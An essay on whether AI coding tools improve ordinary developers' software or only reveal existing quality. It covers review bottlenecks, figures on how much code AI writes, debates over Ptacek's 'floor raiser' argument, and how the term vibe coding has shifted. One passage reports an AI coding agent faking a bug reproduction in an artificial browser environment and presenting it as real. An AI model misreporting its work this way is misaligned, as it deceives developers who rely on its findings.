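# Whether AI coding tools raise the quality of ordinary developers' software or only expose it

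## How software is written, checked and merged, and what AI tools now do

AI coding tools write and change software from instructions in ordinary language. They use large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. Defenders say the tools improve the work of ordinary developers. Critics say they produce more poor work, adding flaws and bulk to code that people already struggle to keep in order. Others say the tools do neither and only show how careful a developer or team already was.

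All of these views concern what happens to a piece of code from when somebody first wants it until somebody else has to change it, perhaps years later. Following one piece of code through that process makes the views easier to understand.

### One small change

Suppose customers of a small online shop complain that they cannot download their old invoices. Someone at the shop writes a request for a feature that lets customers open a past order and save the invoice as a PDF. A developer reads the existing code to learn where the shop stores its orders and how it calculates tax, then writes a first version of the feature, called the draft.

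The developer works on a separate copy of the project and saves progress in commits. A commit is a recorded change to the code, with a note of who made it and when. Version control software keeps every commit, so anyone can later find out when a line was added or undo the change. Once the draft seems to work, the developer opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can review before they join the main version.

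Opening a pull request usually starts some automatic checks. Tests are small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the result with the right answer. For example, a test might create an order for three books at €10 each and check that the invoice comes to €30. Static analysis tools inspect code without running it and warn of likely faults, such as an unused variable or a database query that includes whatever a visitor typed. In code review, another person, or the author acting as checker, then reads the change. Reviewers often ask for revisions, and a change may need several rounds. When the reviewer is satisfied, somebody merges the change (accepts it into the main version) and the shop releases it to customers.

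The invoice code can still be bad at this point, in largely unrelated ways. It may be incorrect, meaning that it doesn't do what it should. For example, if the developer forgot about refunds, the invoice for a partly refunded order will show the old total. A test with a refunded order would catch this error before a customer does.

Security is whether the code withstands deliberate misuse. Suppose each invoice has a web address ending in its number, and the code never checks who is requesting it. Customers who click the proper link get the proper invoice, so the ordinary tests pass. But anyone who changes 1042 to 1043 in the address bar can read a stranger's name, address and purchases. Static analysis can easily miss this flaw too, because the code may contain no record of who is allowed to see which invoice.

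Maintainability is how easily the next person can understand the code and change it. If the developer copied the tax calculation into the invoice code instead of reusing the shop's existing one, nobody will notice a problem until the tax rate changes and someone updates only one of the two copies. Such shortcuts create extra work during maintenance, the stage after release, and programmers call this future work technical debt.

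A tool can make code both more correct and harder to maintain, so judging a claim that AI improves or damages "quality" requires knowing which kind of quality was measured, and when. A count of failed tests on the day of the merge would miss both the open invoices and the copied tax rule.

### From finishing a line to finishing the task

The first widely used AI coding tools suggested the next line or few lines of code as the developer typed. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, is the best-known example. The developer accepts a suggestion with one keystroke. In the invoice case, the developer might type the name of a function for adding up an order and get the code for the addition as a suggestion. The developer still decides what to build and where each part goes, and sees every line as it enters the file, but may not read it.

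Chatbots came next, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. A developer could now ask for a whole function, such as one that turns an order into a PDF, get the code with an explanation, paste it into the project and run it. If it failed, the developer pasted the error message back and asked again. A basic chatbot has access only to the code the developer pastes in, so if the shop's existing tax calculation is in another file, the chatbot will probably write a new one.

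Coding agents remove the need for this pasting. A coding agent is an AI tool that edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. *Conjecture machines*, a Google DeepMind essay on agents in science, similarly distinguishes agents from chatbots by their having a goal and tools to pursue it, and by their ability to break the goal into steps, run several processes in parallel, and detect and correct errors. Given the invoice request, an agent would search the project for the code that handles orders, edit several files, add a test or two and run the full set of tests. If a test fails, the agent uses the error message in its next attempt. It can then open the pull request itself, with a written summary.

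A person may then only make the request and review the code. In vibe coding, a person describes the software they want and accepts the code without reading it.

An agent can repair its own errors only if something reveals them, such as a crash or a failing test. The shop's exposed invoices cause neither. Unless the user specifies who may see what, or the model adds an access check unprompted, the agent can finish with every test passing and the invoices still exposed.

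### Why results do not carry over

Defect counts from studies of line completion can mislead in either direction when applied to agents. They include many mistakes that an agent would now find and fix before anyone saw the draft, so they make agents look worse than they are. They can also make agents look better than they are, because a developer using line completion saw the code arrive a few lines at a time. Someone reviewing an agent's work may get several hundred lines at once, having written none of them, and no study of line completion measured how that affects the review.

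In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied both coding assistants and agents using a single dataset of 300 million work events from 718 firms. The data included coding activity on GitHub (a site where developers store and review code), entries in the task tracker Jira, and calendar appointments. Firms adopted the tools at different times, so the two economists could compare the change at firms that had just adopted them with the change over the same period at firms that had not. This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, works if the two groups would have changed in parallel without the tools.

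Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but only part of either gain reached the firms' software output. For agents, Chen and Stratton trace the shortfall to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision.

More revisions could mean that agents write worse drafts, that they make bigger changes, or that reviewers trust them less and check their work more closely. A count of comments is not enough to distinguish these explanations. The firms used Jellyfish, an engineering analytics platform, and companies that pay to measure their engineers may not be typical. The current version of the study dates from August 2026, too early to cover the agents released that autumn. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents are just faster line completion, because they seem to move work from the person who writes the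 code to the person who checks it.

*When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) gives a similar account from a Google team where people and agents share the work. Writing code became very fast, and the bottleneck moved to reviewing and integrating it. 404 Media's *Google employees internally share memes about how its AI sucks* reports blunter complaints from elsewhere in the company. One meme, which more than 160 colleagues gave a thumbs up, used the film Barbie to represent an author "vibe coding" massive changes and Oppenheimer to represent the code reviewers. The meme uses "vibe coding" loosely, since in the strict sense it involves no reviewers. One employee told 404 Media that with code generation no longer the constraint, "everything else has become the bottleneck", and listed slow tests and builds alongside delays in human review.

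Review can be quick, though. Thomas Ptacek, a developer at the cloud company Fly.io, told Michigan Public (2025) that AI had reduced repetitive coding tasks, and that for code he had written many times before, he could see very quickly whether the AI's version was "crazy or not". His point applies to invoices and PDFs, which most experienced web developers have worked with before, but it applies less to kinds of code the reviewer has never written.

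Findings about code quality can go out of date even within one generation of tools. Most published measurements cover tools from 2024 to early 2026, and the models inside coding agents have changed several times since. A 2024 finding about an agent's draft may be a poor guide to how often a current agent makes the same mistake, though it may still show what reviewers struggle with.

### How much code AI writes in late 2026

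The highest figures come from the companies that make the models. Anthropic disclosed in its stock market listing documents that its model Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, as the French trade publication LeMagIT reported in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). A few months earlier, the company had put Claude's share of newly merged production code at more than 80%, according to *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026).

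The average Anthropic engineer also contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the same listing documents, as reported in the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). This does not show that engineers produced 45 times as much useful software, because a needless second copy of a tax calculation adds to the total just as a good new feature does.

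The share of work that Claude leads is also much smaller than the share of code it writes. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The two percentages have different bases, since research includes much besides programming.

AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% by April 2026, with human developers reviewing the result, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. *Google CEO says 75% of new code is AI generated* describes a move from using AI as a supplement, much like autocomplete, to a workflow that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called "truly agentic". The 25% and 75% figures therefore reflect rather different ways of working, and the rise is not just the spread of a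 single tool.

At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, by contrast, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, the technology news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found more broadly that AI has automated some components of AI research and development, but that humans remain involved and the end-to-end process has not sped up significantly.

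The 88% and 75% figures are compatible because the first is the share of changes that a person steered and the second is the share of code that AI generated. If a developer tells an agent to reuse the existing tax calculation and the agent then rewrites the invoice code, AI has written all of that code and a human has steered the change. People may also have read the code in the remaining 12% of changes, since someone can read and approve a finished change without having steered it.

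Other large companies have given less precise figures. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI wrote 20% to 30% of the code in some projects, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. TechSpot also reports that Meta set a goal for agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups in the last quarter of 2025.

The only figures for developers in general come from surveys. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming software, found that 90% of developers use coding agents every week and that AI generates 47% of code. Sonar, which sells static analysis tools, surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers. They estimated that in 2025 AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed. "Significantly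 assisted" could include a function that a person wrote and a chatbot tidied up. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the Sonar survey and Google's figure cover different work, and that the share for the whole industry remains unmeasured. A reasonable guess for that share in late 2026 is somewhere near half.

High use is weak evidence that developers find the tools good, because some developers have little choice about using them. An Amazon engineer told Michigan Public in October 2025 that management encouraged staff to use AI in all their work, even where there was no reason to, and that anyone who did not become more efficient was presumed to be doing something wrong. The engineer said the effect on work and promotion varied across the company.

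The AI share is even weaker evidence about the code itself. *The 50% Question* (2026), a blog post about Google's earlier milestone, calls the share an "input metric" and recommends measuring outputs instead, such as whether technical debt is rising or falling. That seems right. The post also argues that Google would be unlikely to publish the number unless it had seen good results, which is much less convincing. Google and Anthropic both sell AI models, so they have reason to publish a high figure whether or not their own code has improved.

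## What it means to raise, expose or lower quality

AI can raise the quality of code in one sense while lowering it in another. Suppose five developers each write the shop's invoice feature by hand, and an experienced engineer marks the results out of ten: 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9. Five similar developers then do the job with AI and score 5, 5, 5, 6 and 7. The worst score is higher with AI, which people call raising the floor, and the average rises from 5.2 to 5.6. But the best score (the ceiling) drops from 9 to 7, and the middle score is 5 in both groups.

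Which of these matters most depends on the software. A small shop gains little from a brilliant invoice page, but a terrible one could leak customers' addresses, so the shop should care about the floor. People designing a new kind of database may care more about the ceiling, since everyone can adopt the best design and ignore the rest.

To tell these claims apart, a study would have to give many developers the same task, decide at random who gets AI, and report the whole spread of results. A higher floor would show up as better software in the worst tenth of results, and a lower ceiling as worse software in the best tenth. An average alone is not enough because it can hide large benefits to some users and harm to others, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) warns.

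The marks also depend on when the engineer reads the code. Draft quality is how good the code is before anyone checks it, and shipped quality is how good it is when it reaches users, after review and testing. A tool could improve every draft without changing shipped quality if it only prevents mistakes that reviewers already catch.

### What "expose" can mean

In *Is AI about to expose just how mediocre most developers are?*, the software blogger Rob Bowley uses "expose" in its plainest sense, to reveal something that was already there. Bowley looked at applications built with Lovable, a tool that creates whole programs with little human input. The names in the code were often better than those people choose, and there were no abandoned notes. But the underlying design had the same duplication and tangled logic that Bowley had seen in human teams for years. In Bowley's view, most human code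 is this bad, but founders sell their companies and developers change jobs before the consequences arrive. With AI, teams write poor code faster and face the consequences sooner.

If AI only exposes existing quality, an audit of a team's older, hand-written code should find about as many faults per change as in its AI-written code. The team should also run into trouble after about the same number of changes as before, but in fewer months. If trouble came after fewer changes, AI would have made something worse, not just exposed it. Bowley doesn't report such an audit. The post's estimate that perhaps 5% of the industry has both good engineering skills and the ability to use AI well is a personal guess.

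"Expose" can also mean that AI carries a developer's weaknesses into the software unchanged. Simon Willison (2026), a developer who blogs about AI tools, quotes Chris Ashworth, the creator of the theatre software QLab, who tried the coding agent Claude Code. Ashworth concluded that it can take a bad programmer and "make them faster at making bad programs", and probably does the same for good programmers and good programs. On this view, AI increases the number of bad programs, but each is as bad as it would have been without AI.

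A stronger claim, called the amplifier thesis, is that AI magnifies the strengths and weaknesses a developer or team already has, so careful developers write better code than before and careless ones write worse. The invented figures below show how many flaws might reach users per 100 changes in each case.

| | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 2 | 10 |
| AI raises the floor | 2 | 5 |
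| AI reveals weakness | 2 | 10, but people notice more of them |
| AI passes weakness through | 2 | 10, over many more changes |
| AI multiplies differences | 1 | 15 |

The relevant measure is the gap between teams in flaws per change. The gap narrows if AI improves the weakest teams' work, widens if AI amplifies existing differences, and otherwise stays the same. A total count of flaws can't distinguish these cases, because it also grows when a careless team makes more changes.

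Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, ran a similar test on careers. Using public GitHub records from 2015 to 2025, they compared the same people before and after the release of ChatGPT to see how much of their software's success came from a lasting personal advantage. That advantage should matter less if AI lifts everyone, and more if it multiplies what strong developers can do. After adjusting for people getting older, they estimated the change in the advantage's importance at +0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to +0.23.

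That interval is consistent with a moderate change in either direction. Ibrahim and Zaki also measured success by how many other software packages depend on a person's work, which isn't the same as code quality, and they don't treat the personal factor as ability because it includes visibility and position. The study is more useful for framing the question than for answering it.

"Expose" can also refer to the whole trade rather than to individual developers. TechTrenches' *AI Is a Mirror of Our Engineering Culture* points out that most of the 518 million projects on GitHub are personal, inactive or abandoned, and argues that a model trained on them will reproduce typical, mediocre code. If so, good and bad developers who make the same request should get similar drafts, and their code should differ less. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI reproduces each developer's weaknesses,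 at least for drafts. Both could still be true if good developers ask for better things or fix more of what they get.

### Ptacek's argument for mediocre code

In *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, Fly.io developer Thomas Ptacek makes a well-known case for AI coding tools, part of which concerns quality. The post appeared on 2 June 2025 and drew 695 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News within two hours (Willison, 2025).

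Ptacek starts from the premise that not all code is equally important. He argues that most code on most projects is tedious, that mediocre code is "often fine", and that a developer who puts maximum effort into a random unit test (a test of one small piece of code) is doing something wrong. This is much easier to accept for the code that lays out an invoice than for the code that checks who may open it, so the premise works only if somebody can tell which code is important.

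The next premise is that people write mediocre code too. Ptacek wants developers to stop "kidding ourselves about how good our human first cuts really are". Whatever the figures turn out to be, it seems fair to judge an AI draft against a human baseline, meaning the quality of comparable code written without AI and also still in draft. Many people who complain about AI code are probably comparing it with human code that someone has already reviewed and fixed.

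Ptacek then allows that AI may lower the ceiling on code quality, but says that it raises the floor. Ptacek's own code looks nicer than the code from Gemini 2.5, Google's model at the time, but it is less thorough and sometimes too clever because Ptacek tries to avoid repetition. Gemini's code is repetitive, yet Ptacek writes that "Gemini's floor is higher than my own". Models can also use more algorithms than most developers know. Ptacek concludes that even if AI never produces anything better than mediocre code, people will have less mediocre code to write.

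Most of the argument depends on the claim about the floor, which has little support. It is one experienced developer's judgment, largely about Go, a programming language that Ptacek thinks suits the models unusually well. Ptacek also reads the code line by line and merges almost none of it without edits. The post describes a developer who gives agents 13 tasks before breakfast, then discards three of the results, sends five back with comments and merges five. The worst code this developer merges may be quite good, but the floor for drafts also includes the eight results that didn't pass. A beginner who merged all 13 would have a very different experience of the same tool.

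It is also not clear that AI lowers the ceiling on software quality. One argument is that it does because models learn from mediocre code, but a reader who replied to Bowley's post noted that good developers have mostly seen bad code too. Soohoon Choi, in an essay quoted by Willison (2026), argues that competition will push models towards simple, maintainable code because it is cheaper to generate and maintain. That could well happen, but only if buyers notice bad code before they pay for it, and Bowley's example of founders who sell up in time suggests that buyers often don't.

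### Objections to the argument

Ludicity's blog post *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI* is the angriest reply to Ptacek. It mostly attacks the evidence and says little about floors and ceilings. Ptacek had told readers that anyone who tried and failed to use AI for code six months earlier was not doing what serious users now do. Ludicity asks why enthusiasts sounded just as certain six months earlier. Ptacek had also quoted a friend who felt like he was "sipping rocket fuel" while colleagues without AI stood still. Ludicity answers that people can be sincerely wrong about how productive they are, and adds the equally anecdotal claim that, of some 150 professionals Ludicity had met over the past year or so, none of the impressive ones owed it to AI.

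Later events support both sides of that quarrel. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December" (quoted in Willison, 2026). December 2025 was six months after Ptacek's post. If Karpathy is right, Ludicity had good reason to doubt the claims of mid-2025, but neither essay is much help in judging the agents people use now.

Ludicity also reports a conversation that casts doubt on the idea of a floor. The programmer Nat Bennett had watched AI fix an application's biggest performance problem after a couple of sentences of instruction. It had also made "an insane decision about exceptions", which programs use to handle errors. If one session can produce both, a single score out of ten gives a developer little idea of what to expect.

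In *Genie Tarpit*, Kent Beck, who is known for promoting writing tests before code, disputes the premise that mediocre code is fine. He argues that AI generators produce code that seems to work but is hard to change and gets harder over time. The copied tax rule in the shop's invoice code is a small example.

A possible answer to Beck draws on Charity Majors, whom Willison (2026) also quotes. She wrote that in 2025 code went from being treasured to being "disposable and regenerable". If an agent can rewrite the invoice page from scratch in ten minutes, it matters less that the old version was hard to change. This argument is much more convincing for a standalone page than for the code that stores ten years of orders. Majors doesn't use the point to excuse low standards, and her essay is titled *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*.

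Shipping mediocre code can also make business sense. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer reported in March 2026 that Anthropic built Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, in 10 days, while Microsoft took two to three months to respond with a similar product. A company that is months ahead can fix flaws after the launch. That supports Ptacek's first premise from the company's point of view, though customers run into the flaws in the meantime.

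### Ronacher's two projects

Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, agrees with Ptacek in *GenAI Criticism and Moral Quandaries* (2025) that code is there to be useful and that people filling a shopping cart don't care how artistic the software is. But he says the quality "depends on the effort I put into guiding the tool", rather than on the tool alone.

Two projects at one company show what this means. In September 2025, Ronacher described a new service for sending and receiving email. It was about 40,000 lines long, and AI had written more than 90% of it. Ronacher designed the architecture, reviewed every line, and found the code better organized than it would otherwise have been, because AI had made it easy to keep tidying. The company had also used AI to build a quick, throwaway prototype to test an idea, and the result was a mess of unclear database tables and stray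 files.

The people were presumably about as skilled on both occasions, so the difference probably came from how much care they took. AI therefore doesn't simply expose bad developers, since the same developers can produce both kinds of code with it. But care is not always enough. Ronacher once asked AI for a rate limiter, which restricts how often someone can call a service. The result worked, but it stored its data badly and lacked jitter, the small random delays that stop many programs from retrying at the same instant. Ronacher calls such a fault "easy to fix if you know rate limiters, dangerous if you don't."

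By 2026 Ronacher was still enthusiastic about agents but worried more about volume. *Agent Psychosis* (Ronacher, 2026) called them a huge productivity boost and "massive slop machines if you turn off your brain", and complained of pull requests that take a minute to generate and an hour to review. A month later, *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) compared the situation to a queue in which work arrives faster than anyone can handle it, and noted that the open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting. In July, *The Tower Keeps Rising* (Ronacher, 2026) observed that each change can be reasonable on its own while the developers lose their shared understanding of the system. On this view, asking only whether AI writes good changes ignores the effect of their volume.

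### How better drafts can lead to more flaws

For example, suppose a team makes 100 changes by hand and 10% contain a flaw. Reviewers catch 60% of the flaws, so six get fixed and four ship. With AI, the team makes 200 changes in the same time, and only 8% contain a flaw. Reviewers still catch 60% of the 16 flaws, so an average of 6.4 ship.

Each change is now less likely to ship with a flaw (3.2% instead of 4%), but users meet more flaws in total (6.4 instead of 4) because more changes ship. Defenders and critics can therefore both be right, depending on whether they measure quality by the rate of flaws or the total.

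Now suppose that the reviewers catch only 40% of the flaws because they have twice as much to read. Then 9.6 flaws ship, and both the rate and the total are worse than when people wrote everything by hand, even though the drafts are still better than the human ones.

| | Changes | Flawed drafts | Share caught in review | Flaws shipped | Flaws shipped per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 100 | 10 | 60% | 4 | 4 |
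| With AI | 200 | 16 | 60% | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| With AI, overloaded review | 200 | 16 | 40% | 9.6 | 4.8 |

The number of flaws shipped is the number of changes, times the share that are flawed, times the share of flaws that review misses. To get back to four shipped flaws while making 200 changes, the team would need to cut the share of drafts that are flawed to 5% or get reviewers to catch 75% of flaws. These figures are invented, and real flaws are not all equally serious. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, which shows that reviewers had more to do but not that they missed more flaws.

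There is no single correct way to divide the rise from 4 to 9.6 shipped flaws between the tool and the decline in review, because the split depends on which change is counted first. If the tool comes first, it raises the total from 4 to 6.4 and the decline in review then raises it to 9.6, so the tool adds 2.4 flaws and the decline adds 3.2. If the decline comes first, six flaws ship in 100 hand-written changes at a 40% catch rate, so the decline adds only two flaws and the tool adds the other 3.6. The tool's share of the increase is 43% in the first order and 64% in the second.

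This happens because the causes multiply. A lapse in review does more harm when there are more flawed drafts to miss, and 1.2 of the extra flaws exist only because drafting and review changed together. Forecasters have the same difficulty, and *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that the order of the steps can materially change how much each input seems to contribute. A common solution is the Shapley value, which is the average of each cause's contribution over every possible order. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) applies it to climate models. Here it attributes 3.0 of the extra flaws to the tool and 2.6 to the reviewers.

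That is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't show who was at fault. It splits the 1.2 shared flaws equally only because some split is needed. The result also depends on how the causes are listed. Counting the tool's greater volume and its better drafts as separate causes raises the reviewers' share from 2.6 to about 2.7, although nothing about the team has changed.

The causes may not be separate. If reviewers caught a smaller share of flaws because the tool doubled their work, then none of the 5.6 extra flaws would have shipped without the tool. The team could also have held back some of the changes. With 100 AI-written changes and reviewers again catching 60% of the flaws, only 3.2 flaws would ship, fewer than when the code was written by hand. Comparing such options helps a team decide what to do more than dividing the blame does.

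Even a falling catch rate doesn't prove that reviewers are doing a worse job. Suppose 100 hand-written changes contain five obvious flaws and five subtle ones, and reviewers catch all the obvious ones and one of the subtle ones. If AI prevents two of the obvious flaws, eight flaws remain per 100 changes and reviewers catch four. Their catch rate has dropped from 60% to 50%, though they are working just as hard. Four flaws still ship, so users can't tell that the drafts have improved.

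### Whose code, and compared with what

"Ordinary developers" can mean median professionals, beginners, or people who don't program at all. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that the size and even the direction of AI's effect depend on the person's expertise, how new the task is and how mature the existing code is. A result for one of these groups may therefore not apply to the others, and each group needs a different comparison.

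For the median professional, the natural comparison is with the same kind of change made by a similar developer without AI, after the same review. That comparison can be made for equal work or for equal time. In the example above, the team ships 3.2 flaws per 100 changes with AI and four by hand, so AI does better for equal work. But in the time it takes to make 100 changes by hand, the team using AI ships 6.4 flaws, so AI does worse for equal time. Comparing equal work suits a team with a fixed list of jobs, while comparing equal time suits a team that fills any spare hours with new features. The work itself can also differ. Ronacher said that without AI the email service would have been a different system, with different trade-offs.

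A beginner's AI-assisted code may look better than what the beginner could have written alone but worse than the work of the senior colleague who would otherwise have done the job. Tom Bedor has the first comparison in mind in *AI is a Floor Raiser, not a Ceiling Raiser*, where he writes about people learning a new subject who used to have to make do with material meant for someone with a different background. An employer who gives the senior colleague's work to the beginner should make the second comparison.

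When non-programmers make software with AI, there is often no human-written version to compare it with. *Generative AI and the Transformation of Software Development Practices* (2025) gives the example of a business analyst who asks for a form that collects customer feedback and saves it to a spreadsheet. The paper predicts a great deal of niche software that nobody would have paid developers to write. Professionals build such software too. Ashworth used Claude Code to make a lighting design application in a few days for an audience of three people, and said it would never have been worth the time otherwise.

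One can compare such a program with professional code, with whatever people used before, or with having no program at all. Professional code is the right standard for deciding how far to trust the program, but a program can fall well short of it and still leave its users better off. Compared with having no program, a new one can only add flaws. Its benefits also start from zero, and may stay there if the program isn't used. Ronacher spent two months building tools with Claude, many of which he hardly used.

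It also matters who suffers when the program fails. If Ashworth's application breaks, three people lose some time. But suppose a volunteer builds a sign-up site for a children's sports club that used to keep its members' addresses on paper. The site is more convenient, but it could leak the addresses online, which paper records couldn't, and the parents may not know how the volunteer made it. The argument that the software wouldn't exist otherwise is a good defense when its maker bears the risk, but it is much weaker when other people do.

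New software also changes the average. Imagine 100 professional programs that score 7 out of 10. AI raises them all to 8 and lets beginners make another 100 that score 4. The average score falls from 7 to 6, even though every professional program has improved and the beginners had no software before. In this case, the lower average needn't worry anyone who can tell the two groups apart.

AI coding tools can also affect the software that other people make. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), which uses "vibe coding" loosely to mean building software through AI, presents an economic model of how developers decide whether to start a project and whether to share it. AI makes it easier for them to build on existing packages, but it also reduces the user engagement that rewards the people who maintain those packages, so fewer developers find it worthwhile to share their work. In the model,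 the variety and average quality of shared software can fall, and users can end up worse off, even as AI improves. The result depends on how much maintainers rely on that engagement, so a project whose developers are paid by a large company should be less affected.

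## Whether vibe coding differs in kind from ordinary programming

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post on X, for a way of working in which you "forget that the code even exists". He asked for changes by voice, accepted all of them and stopped reading the diffs, which show what each change adds and removes. When an error message appeared, he pasted it back to the AI without comment. If that didn't fix the bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this was fine for "throwaway weekend projects".

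Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, quoted the whole post a few weeks later and reduced its definition of vibe coding to building software with a language model "without reviewing the code it writes". If a person has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and can explain it to someone else, Willison considers the work ordinary software development, even if AI wrote every line.

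A developer who skims the code and sees that it runs, but couldn't explain it, has done some reviewing, though not enough for Willison to call it software development. A lot of everyday work with AI is probably like this.

Neither man meant the term as an insult. Willison had published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments and wanted people without programming skills to be able to automate tedious tasks. He advised keeping the stakes low and taking care with passwords, private data and services that charge by use, which had left some people with bills of thousands of dollars.

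### How the meaning has moved

Willison was already complaining in March 2025 that people used "vibe coding" for all programming with AI. Researchers have also used the term this broadly. Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, define it as creating and restructuring whole systems through a series of requests in ordinary language. A team that read every line of code would still be vibe coding by that definition. Bonifacic (2026), in *What is vibe coding and why does it get so much hate?*, describes it as more about letting AI handle small problems during coding than about letting it build software from scratch, which is nearly the opposite of Karpathy's weekend projects.

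Karpathy also stretched the term beyond throwaway projects. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, from December 2025, he said he had vibe coded a fast tokenizer (a program that splits text into pieces for a language model) in the programming language Rust, which he would otherwise have had to learn in more depth. The tokenizer was part of nanochat, one of his larger projects.

Several people then proposed separate names for more careful work. In *Vibe engineering* (October 2025), Willison suggested that phrase for a harder and more sophisticated way of building production software with AI. In February 2026, the software engineer Addy Osmani complained in *Agentic Engineering* that "vibe coding" had become a "suitcase term" for everything from a weekend hack to a disciplined process under human oversight. Karpathy chose the name "agentic engineering" on the same day, in a post reproduced in gu-log's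 *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026). He said that professionals now write almost no code directly but supervise the agents that do, with the goal of gaining speed "without any compromise on the quality of the software".

Writers who use these names distinguish vibe coding from other AI-assisted programming in different ways. Martin Fowler, who writes about software design, keeps the original test in *Vibe Coding* (2026), which is whether people look at the code. He calls it agentic programming if they do. kau.sh's *We should go from AI assisted coding to Vibe Engineering* bases the distinction on who owns the design. Karpathy (2026) says in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* that vibe coding raises the floor for everyone, while agentic engineering preserves the standard of professional software.

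Suppose a developer at the online shop tells an agent to reuse the existing tax calculation and to show each invoice only to the customer who placed the order, then merges the code without reading it. Fowler would call this vibe coding. It may not be on the kau.sh view, because the developer made the main design decisions. Karpathy's answer would presumably depend on whether the result was as good as professional work, which the developer doesn't know yet.

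In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) admitted to no longer reviewing every line that agents write, even for production software. Willison trusts Claude Code to correctly write a simple web service that runs a database query and returns the results. Using such code without reviewing it is vibe coding by the 2025 definition, and Willison calls vibe coding "grossly irresponsible" in the same post when other people will use the software. Willison noticed the conflict and felt guilty about it.

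### Other ways of not reading code

Some developers read the tests but not the code. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, Dan Luu reports seeing a workflow with heavy testing and no code review produce much better software than any review-based workflow Luu knew of. Luu admits to being biased after ten years at a company whose testing methods happen to suit today's models. Still, if Luu is right, vibe coding in the strict sense sometimes produces better software than careful review does. The term describes how a person worked and is a poor guide to the quality of the result.

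The value of passing tests as evidence depends heavily on who wrote them. In December 2025 Willison and other developers used agents to write programs in several programming languages that interpret HTML, the language of web pages, and checked them against an existing public test suite. That is much better evidence than tests an agent has written for its own code. Luu once asked an OpenAI coding agent which commit had introduced a bug. The agent named one and made a convincing video of the feature working before that commit and failing after it. Luu tried to reproduce the failure by hand and found that the agent had set up an artificial browser environment to fake it. This was a 2025 model, but a developer who relies on tests alone still has to check that they test the real program.

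Other developers read only the risky parts. At the shop, someone might read the code that controls access to invoices and skip the code that lays out the page. It seems sensible, then, to use "vibe coding" for the parts of a project that nobody read, not for the whole project. Reading selectively can fail, though, if the agent left out the access check, because there are then no risky lines to read and only someone who knows the check should exist will notice that it's missing.

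Programmers copied code they didn't understand long before AI, often from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, began a small audio tool in much this way, by searching Google and imitating what he found. As Willison records, Torvalds then "cut out the middle-man", meaning himself, and had a Google coding agent write it. For someone who would have copied blindly anyway, little has changed except the amount of code. But a person who pastes ten lines from a website usually has to connect them to the rest of the program, which takes some understanding of both, whereas an agent makes those connections itself.

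A vibe coder is much like a shop owner who hires a contractor. The owner doesn't read the code either, but describes a feature, tries it out, complains about any problems and eventually pays. However, the contractor had to write the code that determines who can open an invoice, so the owner can phone to ask how it works. The owner loses that advantage if the contractor goes out of business, and never had it if the contractor was vibe coding.

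Willison compares using agents to being a manager at a large company. If another team provides a service that resizes images, the manager reads the instructions, uses the service and looks at the code only when something goes wrong. But the members of that team have a reputation to protect, and they have presumably read their own code. If they all vibe coded, nobody would have read it. Willison concedes that Claude Code "does not have a professional reputation", and each time it gets something right unsupervised, Willison is more likely to trust it at the wrong moment.

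### The case for a difference in kind

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, made the classic objection to programming in ordinary language in a note from the late 1970s, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He thought the few simple rules of formal notation, which many people see as a burden, help programmers by excluding all sorts of nonsense that is hard to avoid in everyday language. He argued that mathematics had stagnated while people wrote it in words and advanced once they adopted symbols. He suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be hard both to build and to use. They did take more than 40 years to arrive, but Karpathy's weekend projects suggest that they are easy to use, at least when it hardly matters exactly what the program does.

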